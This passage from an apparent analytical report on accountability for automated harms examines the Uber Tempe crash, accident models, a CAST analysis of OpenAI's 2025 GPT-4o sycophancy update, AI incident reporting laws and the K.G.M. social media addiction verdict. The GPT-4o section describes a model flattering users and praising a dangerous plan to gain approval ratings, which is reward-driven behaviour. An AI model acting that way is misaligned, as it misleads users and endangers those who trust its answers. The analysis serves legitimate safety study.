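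Several of these were probably but-for causes. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. When a British research center repeated the scene with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber's simulation showed that software it had finished by September 2018 would have braked more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

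The but-for test does not rank these causes, so the board made a judgment when it called one "probable" and the others "contributing". Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead emphasized the company's ineffective safety culture. At the meeting that settled the finding, he called the actions of both the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem" (Transport Topics, 2019).

Part of the deeper problem was automation complacency, a well-known human weakness. People are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse at it as the system gets more reliable. Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times without a crash. Suppose, for illustration, that one trip in 10,000 requires an emergency takeover. An operator would have a 99.3% chance of meeting no emergency in 73 trips, and could easily conclude that looking away was safe. Uber's fleet had driven the route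 about 50,000 times, so at the same rate the company should have expected about five emergencies.

Uber also had less excuse than a single operator because it trained its operators to expect pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block, yet its software could not predict that they would. It had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings. The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the events were predictable "except for the exact time and place", which is close to what the law would call statistical knowledge.

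### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. Because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighboring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gave no reasons, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company's safety culture. The local office then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

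The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for failures they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system had too much water in it. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Newspapers nevertheless attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses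 in the 1980s. The press blamed the machine, partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to its manufacturer before the story became public.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. Vasquez had considerable control at the moment of the crash, since the NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided it by watching the road. But she had no control over the crew size, the disabled brakes or the unwatched recordings. Her guilt is therefore compatible with Elish's argument, which is more about the people who escaped blame than the person who received it.

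### Why the NTSB does not assign blame

The NTSB's regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and the board regards fault as irrelevant to its task of preventing accidents. A federal statute also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident.

The usual justification is that investigators depend on companies and witnesses for information, and people who expect a report to be used against them will disclose less. Uber gave the NTSB its vehicle data and internal documents, and ran simulations that made its earlier software look bad. The bar also keeps jurors from treating a finding of probable cause as a verdict. The board applies no legal standard of care, and its choice among several but-for causes depends partly on what would help prevent the next crash.

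Despite the statute, an agency that declines to assign blame can still influence where the public places it. News reports of the plea repeated the board's finding that Vasquez's inattention was the main cause.

### Three models of how accidents happen

Investigators decide what to look for partly from a theory of how accidents happen. In the British psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, a hazardous system has several layers of defense, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the layers line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which people at the scene commit, from latent conditions, which designers and managers create long before. Vasquez's inattention was an active failure, and the decision to run the car with one operator was a latent condition.

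Layers of checks provide much less protection if they share a weakness. Suppose a product must pass three checks, each of which misses a certain fault one time in ten. If the misses are independent, the fault gets past all three one time in a thousand. If all three checks rely on the same misleading measure, it could get past them as often as one time in ten.

Reason's model explains how defenses fail on a particular day, but it is less useful for explaining why they weaken over time. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen addressed that problem in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which describes work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond one the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. Managers push staff away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from overwork by finding easier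 ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary.

People often can't see that boundary. In a system with several defenses, skipping one of them usually has no visible effect, so nobody learns from it. Whether one person can safely cut a corner also depends on which corners people in other departments are cutting. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had handled its design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable at different times. Each was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see how the decisions combined.

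Rasmussen therefore puts little weight on the act that sets off an accident. If a safety measure had prevented that act, another one would probably have set off the same accident later. Campaigns for a better safety culture help, but only for as long as someone keeps them up. Rasmussen thinks making the boundary visible to the people approaching it is more promising.

Rasmussen describes optimization pressure acting on people. Staff try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or effort. A company that runs A/B tests changes its product in much the same way. Neither process requires anyone to intend harm, and in both, harm that nobody measures has no effect on which changes people keep.

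The American engineer Nancy Leveson built on Rasmussen's work in a theory called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Every hazardous system has a control structure, which consists of the people, rules and software meant to keep it within safe limits, and the feedback between them. Each controller, whether an engineer, an executive, a regulator or a piece of software, acts on a model of the system's current state, and that model becomes inaccurate when feedback is missing, late or misleading. An accident can therefore happen even when every part works as its designers specified. This makes the theory well suited to engagement-optimized products, because when they do harm, often no part has failed.

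Leveson's method for analyzing accidents is CAST, or Causal Analysis based on System Theory. An analyst starts with the hazard and the limit that should have prevented it, and maps the controllers responsible for that limit. For each controller, the analyst asks what it did and why that seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, the analyst looks for flaws in the whole structure, such as poor communication or commercial pressure, and recommends changes.

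### What OpenAI reported about the update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff usually tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into a single model. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, memory made the flattery worse.

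Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a model becomes noticeably sycophantic once the total push toward agreement exceeds 10. The ratings add 5, memory adds 4 and the recent data adds 3. Each change passes its own test easily, but together they reach 12. Removing any one of them would bring the total below 10, so each is a but-for cause, even though none would have done harm alone.

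OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the user ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared. Laboratory evidence that training on human approval produces flattery makes the ratings a plausible cause, but it does not show how much they contributed in this case.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's review. It generally scored well on offline tests, which staff run before any user sees a model, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, an exercise OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been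 discussing the risk for some time.

The company chose to rely on the metrics over the testers' impressions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

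### A short CAST analysis

The hazard is that ChatGPT encourages a user's false belief or dangerous plan because agreement wins approval. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy that should have prevented this. The table lists what each group of controllers did. It follows OpenAI's account, but some of the beliefs are inferred from what the groups did.

| Controller | Action | What made it seem reasonable | Missing feedback |
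|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff | Added the ratings and combined them with other changes | Each change had looked beneficial separately | A measure of how sycophantic the combined model was |
| Staff running offline tests | Passed the model | Good scores had served as a sign of a useful model | Any test of the rule against sycophancy |
| Safety reviewers | Cleared the model | The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users | Evidence of harm to ordinary users who meant no harm |
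| Expert testers | Said that the model felt off | They took the problem to be one of tone and style | Research on emotional reliance, which was not yet part of the launch process |
| People who approved the launch | Released the model | Test users liked it, and the objections were subjective | Information about why users liked it |

Users belong in the control structure too, because their ratings shaped the model. Someone who gives a thumbs up to a flattering reply is judging a single answer. They can't see how a franker model would have replied, and may not know that the rating will affect the replies other people get.

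The most serious flaw, visible only when the rows are compared, is that the A/B test shared a weakness with the training reward it was supposed to check. As Rasmussen puts it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in A/B tests, and it had just added the same kind of rating to the reward. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs up would tend to do well in a test that counted those ratings, so the test was less of a separate layer of defense than it appeared.

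By OpenAI's account, the vibe check was the only check before launch that detected a sign of the problem. It failed because the testers could not name what they had noticed, and because an impression was not enough to stop a launch. Uber's cameras in Tempe could have revealed distracted operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. At both companies, the people who could have acted on useful information either did not receive it or gave it too little weight.

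OpenAI's promised changes address much of this. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavior or personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and more detailed public notes on each update.

But none of the listed changes removes users' ratings from training. In Rasmussen's terms, OpenAI strengthened its defenses but left in place the pressure that had weakened them. The ratings may be worth keeping, since a thumbs down usually does mean that something went wrong. If Rasmussen is right, though, the new defenses will also tend to weaken, for example when a rival's launch is near and acting on a tester's doubts would delay OpenAI's own by a month. A full CAST analysis would therefore cover who can override a tester's objection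 and how often they do.

### What the method finds and what it leaves out

CAST is useful here because it finds causes someone can fix. An inquiry into fault might have stopped at the people who approved the launch despite a warning. Their replacements would have had the same tests and the same unexplained sense that something was off. CAST also explains how a process in which most people did their jobs competently can produce a harmful product, which the labels "intentional" and "unintentional" don't describe well.

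CAST can also make it seem that nobody did anything wrong, because it can show that every controller acted reasonably on the information it had. That is too generous when the organization chose what information to collect. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and someone either decided that the launch process would not test for it or let that happen by default. A tort lawyer would ask whether a careful company would have tested for it, and whether anyone consciously disregarded the risk by not testing. CAST can uncover the facts needed to answer those questions, but it has no standard for judging them.

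Another difficulty is that OpenAI investigated itself. In its unusually frank post-mortem, the company admits that the launch was "the wrong call", but it doesn't identify who made that decision or what targets they were working toward. It lists "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests measure without saying how much they counted. The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries filled part of the gap by reporting that users returned more often to the version OpenAI chose. Their reporting makes commercial pressure a possible cause, which OpenAI's own account hardly mentions.

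The Tempe investigation shows how outsiders can test an account against records. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's built-in tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no activity at that time, and a streaming service's records showed that a program had been playing on her phone for the whole trip. The NTSB could therefore reject her account. Her lawyers later said instead that she had been reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the first. No outside body has tested OpenAI's account against its training records.

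OpenAI's public explanations also lack the protection given to NTSB reports, which Congress has barred from use in civil suits for damages. People who have sued over GPT-4o can try to use the company's admissions against it, so explaining an error candidly carries a legal risk. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing as much as it did, but that risk may lead other companies to publish less.

No safety operator sits between ChatGPT and the person it is talking to, so the user, as the nearest human, could become the moral crumple zone. A user who acts on the chatbot's encouragement may look like the obvious cause of what follows, much as Vasquez did. But unlike Vasquez, the user never accepted the job of catching the system's errors, so shifting the blame to the user is harder to justify.

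### Investigating AI incidents from outside

Existing incident databases can't support this kind of analysis, because they rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for deeper investigations. It is meant for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, though parts of it apply to other AI systems, and it uses the GPT-4o update as an example. It sorts causes into three groups:

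- System factors are present every time people use a product, such as its training data, reward signals and standing instructions.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a misleading web page.
- Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the system takes in information, interprets it, makes decisions or acts. The term does not imply that the system has a human-like mind.

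Suppose a user tells ChatGPT about a plan to stop taking a prescribed drug, and the chatbot praises the plan. The reward for thumbs-up ratings is a system factor. A stored note that the user distrusts doctors is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is that the chatbot treats the user's enthusiasm as evidence that the plan is sound. Each suggests a different fix. An investigator who saw only the conversation might find the error and miss the reward behind it.

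To trace such causes, investigators need records that only the company has. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs of the inputs and outputs of each part of a system, and a log of changes to the training data, feedback and learning methods for every new version. After a serious incident, investigators might also need secure access to the exact version involved, which for the April update would be the one OpenAI withdrew. They could then run their own tests for sycophancy on that version and search the change log for the adjustment that mattered most.

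Keeping everything forever would be expensive and would endanger users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that companies extend when an investigation is needed. They cite Anthropic's practice at the time of keeping conversations for 30 days, or up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Thirty days would suit a case where an agent deletes someone's files, because the owner soon notices. It suits engagement harms less well, because a user may become dependent on a chatbot over many months, and the early conversations could be gone by the time a relative reports it.

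Ezell and colleagues also explain why analysis inside the company is not enough. Outsiders can't check it or use it to hold the company to account, the company may not use the best available methods, and it has little incentive to share some of what it finds. OpenAI's post-mortem is a partial exception to the last point.

Laws now require companies to report some incidents, but the American ones probably would not have covered the April update. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 covers four kinds of event: access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. A chatbot that flatters millions of people fits none of these categories.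 The EU's AI Act covers serious harm to a person's health, even if a system causes it indirectly, but someone would first have to link a particular illness to the product.

Sidhu and colleagues point out another gap. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That finding supports OpenAI's conclusion that it should have listened to its testers. A reporting system that accepted hunches from staff and complaints from users might have revealed the problem earlier, though it would also bring in many false alarms.

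A reported incident still has to be investigated. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled on the NTSB, to investigate failures independently. Such a board could compel a company to hand over its change logs. It could also trace causes up to executives and their targets, as the NTSB traced them from Vasquez to Uber's managers and the state of Arizona.

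The model would need adapting because a car crash has a time, a place and a wreck to examine, while the harm from an engagement-optimized product may be spread thinly over millions of people. How to count incidents when one model harms many people is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A board that waited for a single dramatic event might never open a case on a product that slightly worsened many lives. The board would need to be able to investigate a product or a change to one, just as the NTSB sometimes studies a type of accident instead of a single crash.

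The new board's findings might also be of little direct use to the people harmed. If Congress gave its reports the same protection as the NTSB's, plaintiffs suing for damages could not use them as evidence. They would have to prove cause and fault with their own evidence, including internal documents obtained from the company through the courts.

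## The Los Angeles jury trial against Meta and YouTube

On March 25, 2026, a 20-year-old woman who had obtained such documents won the first verdict by an American jury in a social media addiction case. The court identified her as K.G.M., and her lawyers called her Kaley. She had sued Meta over Instagram, Google over YouTube, and the companies behind TikTok and Snapchat, which settled before the trial. After five weeks of evidence, the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and that their negligence had harmed her. Kaley did not have to prove that anyone had wanted her to become ill, so the case is a useful example of how tort law handles an engagement objective.

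### The negligence claim

Kaley's claims at trial were for negligence and negligent failure to warn, so she had to prove fault, which strict liability would not have required. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) nonetheless describes the verdict as treating the apps as defective products.

The negligence claims also required that the companies owe her a duty of care. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated California cases, allowed those claims to proceed in October 2023. According to The Star's *Kids suing social media over addiction find a win amid losses* (2023), Kuhl pointed to the "obvious inequality" between "unsophisticated minors" and companies with total control over how their platforms worked. The inequality is especially large with an engagement-optimized feed, because a child cannot see or change the feed's objective.

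A company breaches its duty if it designs or runs its product less carefully than a reasonable company would. Kaley's lawyers pointed to endless feeds (infinite scroll), videos that start by themselves (autoplay) and notifications. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader, says in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that the company designed infinite scroll and autoplay to increase time spent, and chose notifications for how often they brought people back. He says nobody reviewed these features for the harm they might do by themselves. The missing review is better evidence of negligence than the aim of increasing time spent, because that aim is lawful, but a careful company would check what else its methods do to children.

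Béjar also describes a gentler design that Instagram once used, a message telling users they were "all caught up" when they reached the end of the new posts. Instagram later put suggested posts at the bottom of the feed so people could keep scrolling. The company therefore knew how to build a stopping point, which makes it harder to argue that endless feeds were unavoidable.

The failure-to-warn claim concerned what the companies told families. Meta argued that Kaley had never read Instagram's terms of service, so a warning would have made no difference. Kuhl noted in a Los Angeles Superior Court order (2025) that Kaley's expert on warnings had called for large, prominent ones, not a paragraph in the terms. Kaley's mother testified that she learned of the dangers from the television program *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps, and that she would never have given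 her a phone if she had known earlier. Hindsight may have influenced her answer, but it is a but-for argument that jurors could assess without understanding how a feed ranks posts.

### Where Kuhl drew the line between design and content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta argued that it covered Kaley's claims because infinite scroll had merely led her to watch other people's content. Kuhl disagreed, reasoning that a company can be liable for harm that comes from a feature even if the feature drives someone to keep consuming harmful content. She cited an earlier California decision that refused to grant immunity just because the plaintiff would have had no claim without someone else's content. Content and design can therefore both be but-for causes of the same injury.

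The companies also relied on the First Amendment, which protects a publisher's choices about what to print and how to arrange it. Kuhl replied that features such as endless scroll affect how people use a platform "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed." The table shows how she treated the main features and complaints before the trial.

| Feature or complaint | Kuhl's treatment |
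|---|---|
| What users' posts and videos contained | Protected by Section 230 |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Open to the jury |
| Notifications that increase time spent | Open to the jury |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Open to the jury |
| Rewards that keep users checking the app | Open to the jury |
| Display of the number of likes | Not at issue, because the plaintiffs did not base their claims on it |
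| Recommendations and curated feeds | No separate ruling in the 2025 order |

Google had asked Kuhl to exclude recommendations and curated feeds. She refused to consider them separately because California procedure lets a judge dispose of a whole claim before trial, but not of one feature within it.

This leaves the legal position of machine-learned ranking less clear than that of simpler features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which need no machine learning. Ranking is the feature most like a publisher's choice of what to print. The fifteen-year-old in the video app example might therefore have a harder case than Kaley, because the feed harmed her by selecting distressing videos. Her lawyers would probably do better to focus on autoplay or late-night notifications than on the ranking model.

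Other courts disagree about which claims over platform design can proceed, so a plaintiff's chances can depend on which court hears the case. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed that state's claims about addictive design to proceed (Hollingsworth LLP, 2026). But a federal judge hearing other states' claims against Meta held that Section 230 protected infinite scroll, autoplay and some notifications (Quartz, 2026).

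### What the jurors heard

Kaley testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, although Michigan Public reports that she started using Instagram at 11. She said she was on social media "all day long" as a child and would run to the bathroom at school to check how many likes her posts had. As she compared herself with others and used filters to improve her appearance, she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's looks.

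Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting and keeping young users. According to one, Meta had to attract children as "tweens" if it wanted to "win big with teens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Like the documents on Facebook's 2018 ranking change, these are good evidence of what the company was trying to increase. They also suggest that it knew children below its age limit were using the app. But by themselves they don't show that anyone knew those children were becoming ill. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued in closing that other documents showed top officials at both companies knew their products were harming young people.

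Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety had always been a priority. He asked why anyone would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. That reasoning holds only if engagement is a good proxy for benefit to the user. Kaley gave a counterexample when she testified that she kept returning to the apps while they made her feel worse about herself.

The defence offered other explanations for her illness. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and Meta said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. Meta's point about the therapists is relevant but limited, because a therapist who never asks about social media is unlikely to record it as a cause.

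YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, and that Kaley had used it less as she grew older. Its data showed that she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for an average of about one minute a day. This is strong evidence against the claim that infinite scroll on Shorts harmed her. But Shorts launched in 2020, when she was a teenager, and the figure leaves out the ordinary videos she had been watching since she was 6. It also has little bearing on her claim that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction.

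### General and specific causation

Courts in cases like this distinguish general causation (whether this kind of product can cause this kind of harm in anyone) from specific causation (whether it did so in the plaintiff).

Kaley's side relied on expert witnesses to show general causation. One of them, Dr. Bagot, concluded that features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and appearance-altering filters could contribute to compulsive use and psychiatric harm. The companies tried to exclude most of this testimony, partly by arguing that it violated Section 230, as Clough (2025) explains in *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm*. In September 2025, Kuhl allowed 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation to testify, according to Bronstad's (2025) *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*. She found their methods reliable and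 left the jury to decide whether their conclusions were right.

The companies maintained throughout the trial that science had not proved that social media causes mental health problems. The evidence is stronger for some links in the causal chain than for others. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a browser extension, Purpose Mode, that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations from social media sites. Scientific American reports that participants in a small study spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites and felt less distracted. This supports the claim that the features increase use, but it does not show that the extra use causes depression or body dysmorphia. That claim is harder to prove, and it is where the experts' opinions mattered most.

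Even convincing evidence of general causation may leave specific causation unproved. Suppose that 10 in 100 teenagers become depressed without an app, and 15 in 100 do if they use it heavily. The app causes 5 extra cases among every 100 heavy users, so general causation is established. But 10 of the 15 depressed users would have become depressed anyway. If we know nothing else about one of them, the chance that the app caused her depression is 5/15, or about 33%. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so she would need evidence about herself, such as when her symptoms began and whether they eased when she stopped using the app.

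This calculation includes only people who would otherwise have stayed well. Kaley claimed that social media had worsened her mental health, and an app can worsen someone's depression even if she would have been depressed without it. When TikTok's owner argued before trial that Kaley's problems predated her use of its app, Kuhl let the jury decide whether the app had contributed to or increased them.

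Under the substantial factor test, both sides' accounts can therefore be partly true. Abuse at home might have made Kaley depressed, and social media might have made the depression worse. The abuse might also have led her to spend more time on her phone, so that her heavy use was partly a result of her distress. Her hours online would then be weaker evidence that social media made her ill, but this would not excuse a company whose design aggravated the problem. Meta's statement that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" is also only a partial answer, because Kaley did not have to show that a single app was responsible.

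A later case shows how much specific causation can matter. A Florida teenager known as R.K.C. was due to be the plaintiff in the second trial of the Los Angeles litigation. Meta said its evidence showed that he had averaged less than 10 minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram, and had created most of the accounts in question six months before filing suit. *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that he dropped his claims against Meta in July 2026 without receiving any payment from it. His lawyers cited the outcome of the litigation so far and his worries about a long trial. Whatever the reason, general evidence about addictive design would have been of limited help to a plaintiff who had hardly used the product.

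### The verdict and the division of damages

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Fortune (2026). California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree on each claim, and ten sided with Kaley. The other two consistently opposed holding the companies liable. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the jury also found that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, when minors used them, and had failed to give adequate warning.

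This finding falls short of what the law's scale of fault calls knowledge, which requires practical certainty that the product will injure someone. A company can know that its product is dangerous without being that certain, just as a driver who speeds past a school knows that speeding there is dangerous but expects to hit no one.

The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and divided the compensatory and punitive damages accordingly. Compensatory damages pay for the plaintiff's losses, while punitive damages punish the defendant and deter others.

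| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The percentages divide responsibility between the two defendants still in the case, so they add up to 100% without any share for TikTok, Snapchat or Kaley's home life. They are not estimates of what caused her depression. A jury could hold Meta responsible for 70% of the damages even if it thought that social media accounted for a fairly small part of her illness.

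The verdict also does not identify which feature hurt her. Kuhl had ruled that harms from different features of the same platform were not separate claims, so the jurors could consider each platform's design as a whole. That helps a plaintiff who used the features together and can't separate their effects. But an engineer who wanted to fix Instagram would learn little from the verdict about whether to remove autoplay or reduce notifications.

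### What a finding of malice requires

Jurors could award punitive damages only if they found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. California's Civil Code defines malice as either conduct intended to cause injury or despicable conduct carried on with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, so jurors could find malice without finding that the companies wanted to hurt Kaley. Oppression also involves conscious disregard, while fraud involves deliberate deception or concealment. The plaintiff must prove one of the three by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for negligence.

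The jury's finding is therefore compatible with a company that would have preferred Kaley to stay well. Social Media Victims Law Center, the law firm that represents her, reports in *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google* (2026) that Kuhl later upheld the award against Meta based on its "willful and conscious disregard" for child safety. That corresponds to recklessness on the scale of fault, although "despicable" adds a moral judgment that ordinary recklessness does not require.

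The Civil Code also limits whose state of mind counts. To win punitive damages from a corporation, a plaintiff must show that an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice, oppression or fraud, or authorized or approved such conduct. In the video app example, a warning that never got past the analyst would not be enough. The coders who label AI incidents have no comparable rule.

It is harder to say whether the companies intended the addiction. Kaley's lawyers argued that the companies deliberately designed their platforms to be addictive. A company that keeps infinite scroll because it increases time spent would still want the feature if no user became depressed, so depression is a side effect, like the car that burns when Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money. Compulsive use is different because it produces some of the extra time. If the company planned to make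 people unable to stop, it intended the compulsion as a means to engagement, even if it did not intend the depression that followed. A company that only wanted an enjoyable feed, and didn't notice that some people couldn't put it down, intended neither the compulsion nor the depression.

### Objections to the verdict

Many critics reject the distinction between design and content. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), asks readers to imagine an Instagram with all the same features but only videos of paint drying. He argues that no one would become addicted to it, so the features matter only because of the content they deliver. The law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction "illusory" because arranging and distributing other people's content is what a publisher does. He warns that plaintiffs will always sue over design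 if that gets them around Section 230.

The paint example shows that the harm requires content, but not that the design is irrelevant. A slot machine that never paid out would attract few gamblers either, but a machine's lights and speed can still affect how long people play. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor who specializes in Section 230, similarly asks readers to imagine a slot machine that knows your favorite games, buzzes in your pocket when your friends start playing, and spins again unless you opt out. He argues that Section 230 mainly exists to spare platforms the crushing burden of moderating content, and that a claim against an engagement-maximizing feature does not impose that burden.

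Dickinson's argument works better for some features than others. A company can turn off autoplay without looking at any posts. But to stop a feed from promoting distressing videos, it would have to identify them, which is much closer to moderation. Some of Kaley's injuries were also closely tied to content. An endless feed can keep a child awake whatever it shows, but the effect of comparing yourself with other people's photographs depends on what is in them. Goldman's objection is therefore weak for autoplay and notifications but quite strong for ranking.

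Another objection is that the proof of causation was too weak, given the abuse documented in Kaley's records. Dickinson agrees that it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature caused her harm, but he expects this part of the verdict to be difficult to overturn because appeal courts generally defer to juries on questions of evidence and causation. Even if the finding survives appeal, it is weak scientific evidence of what social media does to other teenagers, because it rests on ten jurors' view of one woman's history.

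As critics also point out, a single jury verdict sets no precedent, and later juries may disagree with this one. But Goldman explains in Bansal (2026), *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that bellwether trials help the parties judge whether similar claims are likely to succeed and what each might be worth. More than 3,300 lawsuits over social media addiction were pending in California's state courts by the time YouTube settled with R.K.C., according to EducationHQ. If each were worth as much as Kaley's, the total would be almost $20 billion. R.K.C.'s case suggests that many are worth far less, so the parties would need verdicts in a range of cases to make a sensible estimate.

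### The appeals and the later bellwether cases

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. In early June, Meta argued that Section 230 entitled it to a complete victory because Kaley was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Kuhl denied the motions on June 9. She found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages (MLex, 2026, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*) and again rejected the Section 230 and First Amendment defences.

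Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports, and YouTube also appealed that month. Goldman expects the companies to raise causation, free speech and Section 230, and to argue that product liability law was made for physical products and physical injuries. Dickinson thinks the main dispute will be over where to draw the line between design and content. If the appeals court draws that line differently, Kaley could lose even if the court accepts all the jury's factual findings.

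No other individual plaintiff's case had reached a verdict by early November. R.K.C. settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta. In August, another teenager dropped a case against Meta, Google and Snap before trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026). Two more teenagers, Kadence from Mississippi and Shawna from Illinois, were then due to have their claims heard together. TikTok and YouTube settled first, Meta during jury selection at the end of October, and Snap on November 2. The terms are confidential.

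Before the trial, the two sides disagreed over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence matters for specific causation, the question of whether the apps harmed these particular teenagers. Jurors may blame the apps too much if they hear nothing about violence at home, and may overlook what the apps added if they hear a great deal about it.

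The settlements are not admissions of liability, and they leave the parties with less information about the remaining cases. Dickinson thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win, because causation is a subtle argument to make to a jury that already dislikes them. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* reports that all four companies settled the first bellwether case in the separate federal litigation, brought by a Kentucky school district, for $27 million. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states does not bind individual plaintiffs. The next federal bellwether trial is due in February 2027, and Kuhl's court has more trials scheduled for that year.

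## The states' cases against Meta and proof across a whole population

New Mexico won its jury trial against Meta on March 24, 2026, a day before K.G.M. won her verdict in Los Angeles. Because its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued on behalf of the public, the state did not have to show that Instagram had made any particular teenager ill. It could rely on evidence about large numbers of people, even if that evidence would not prove what happened to any one of them.

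### Deception and public nuisance

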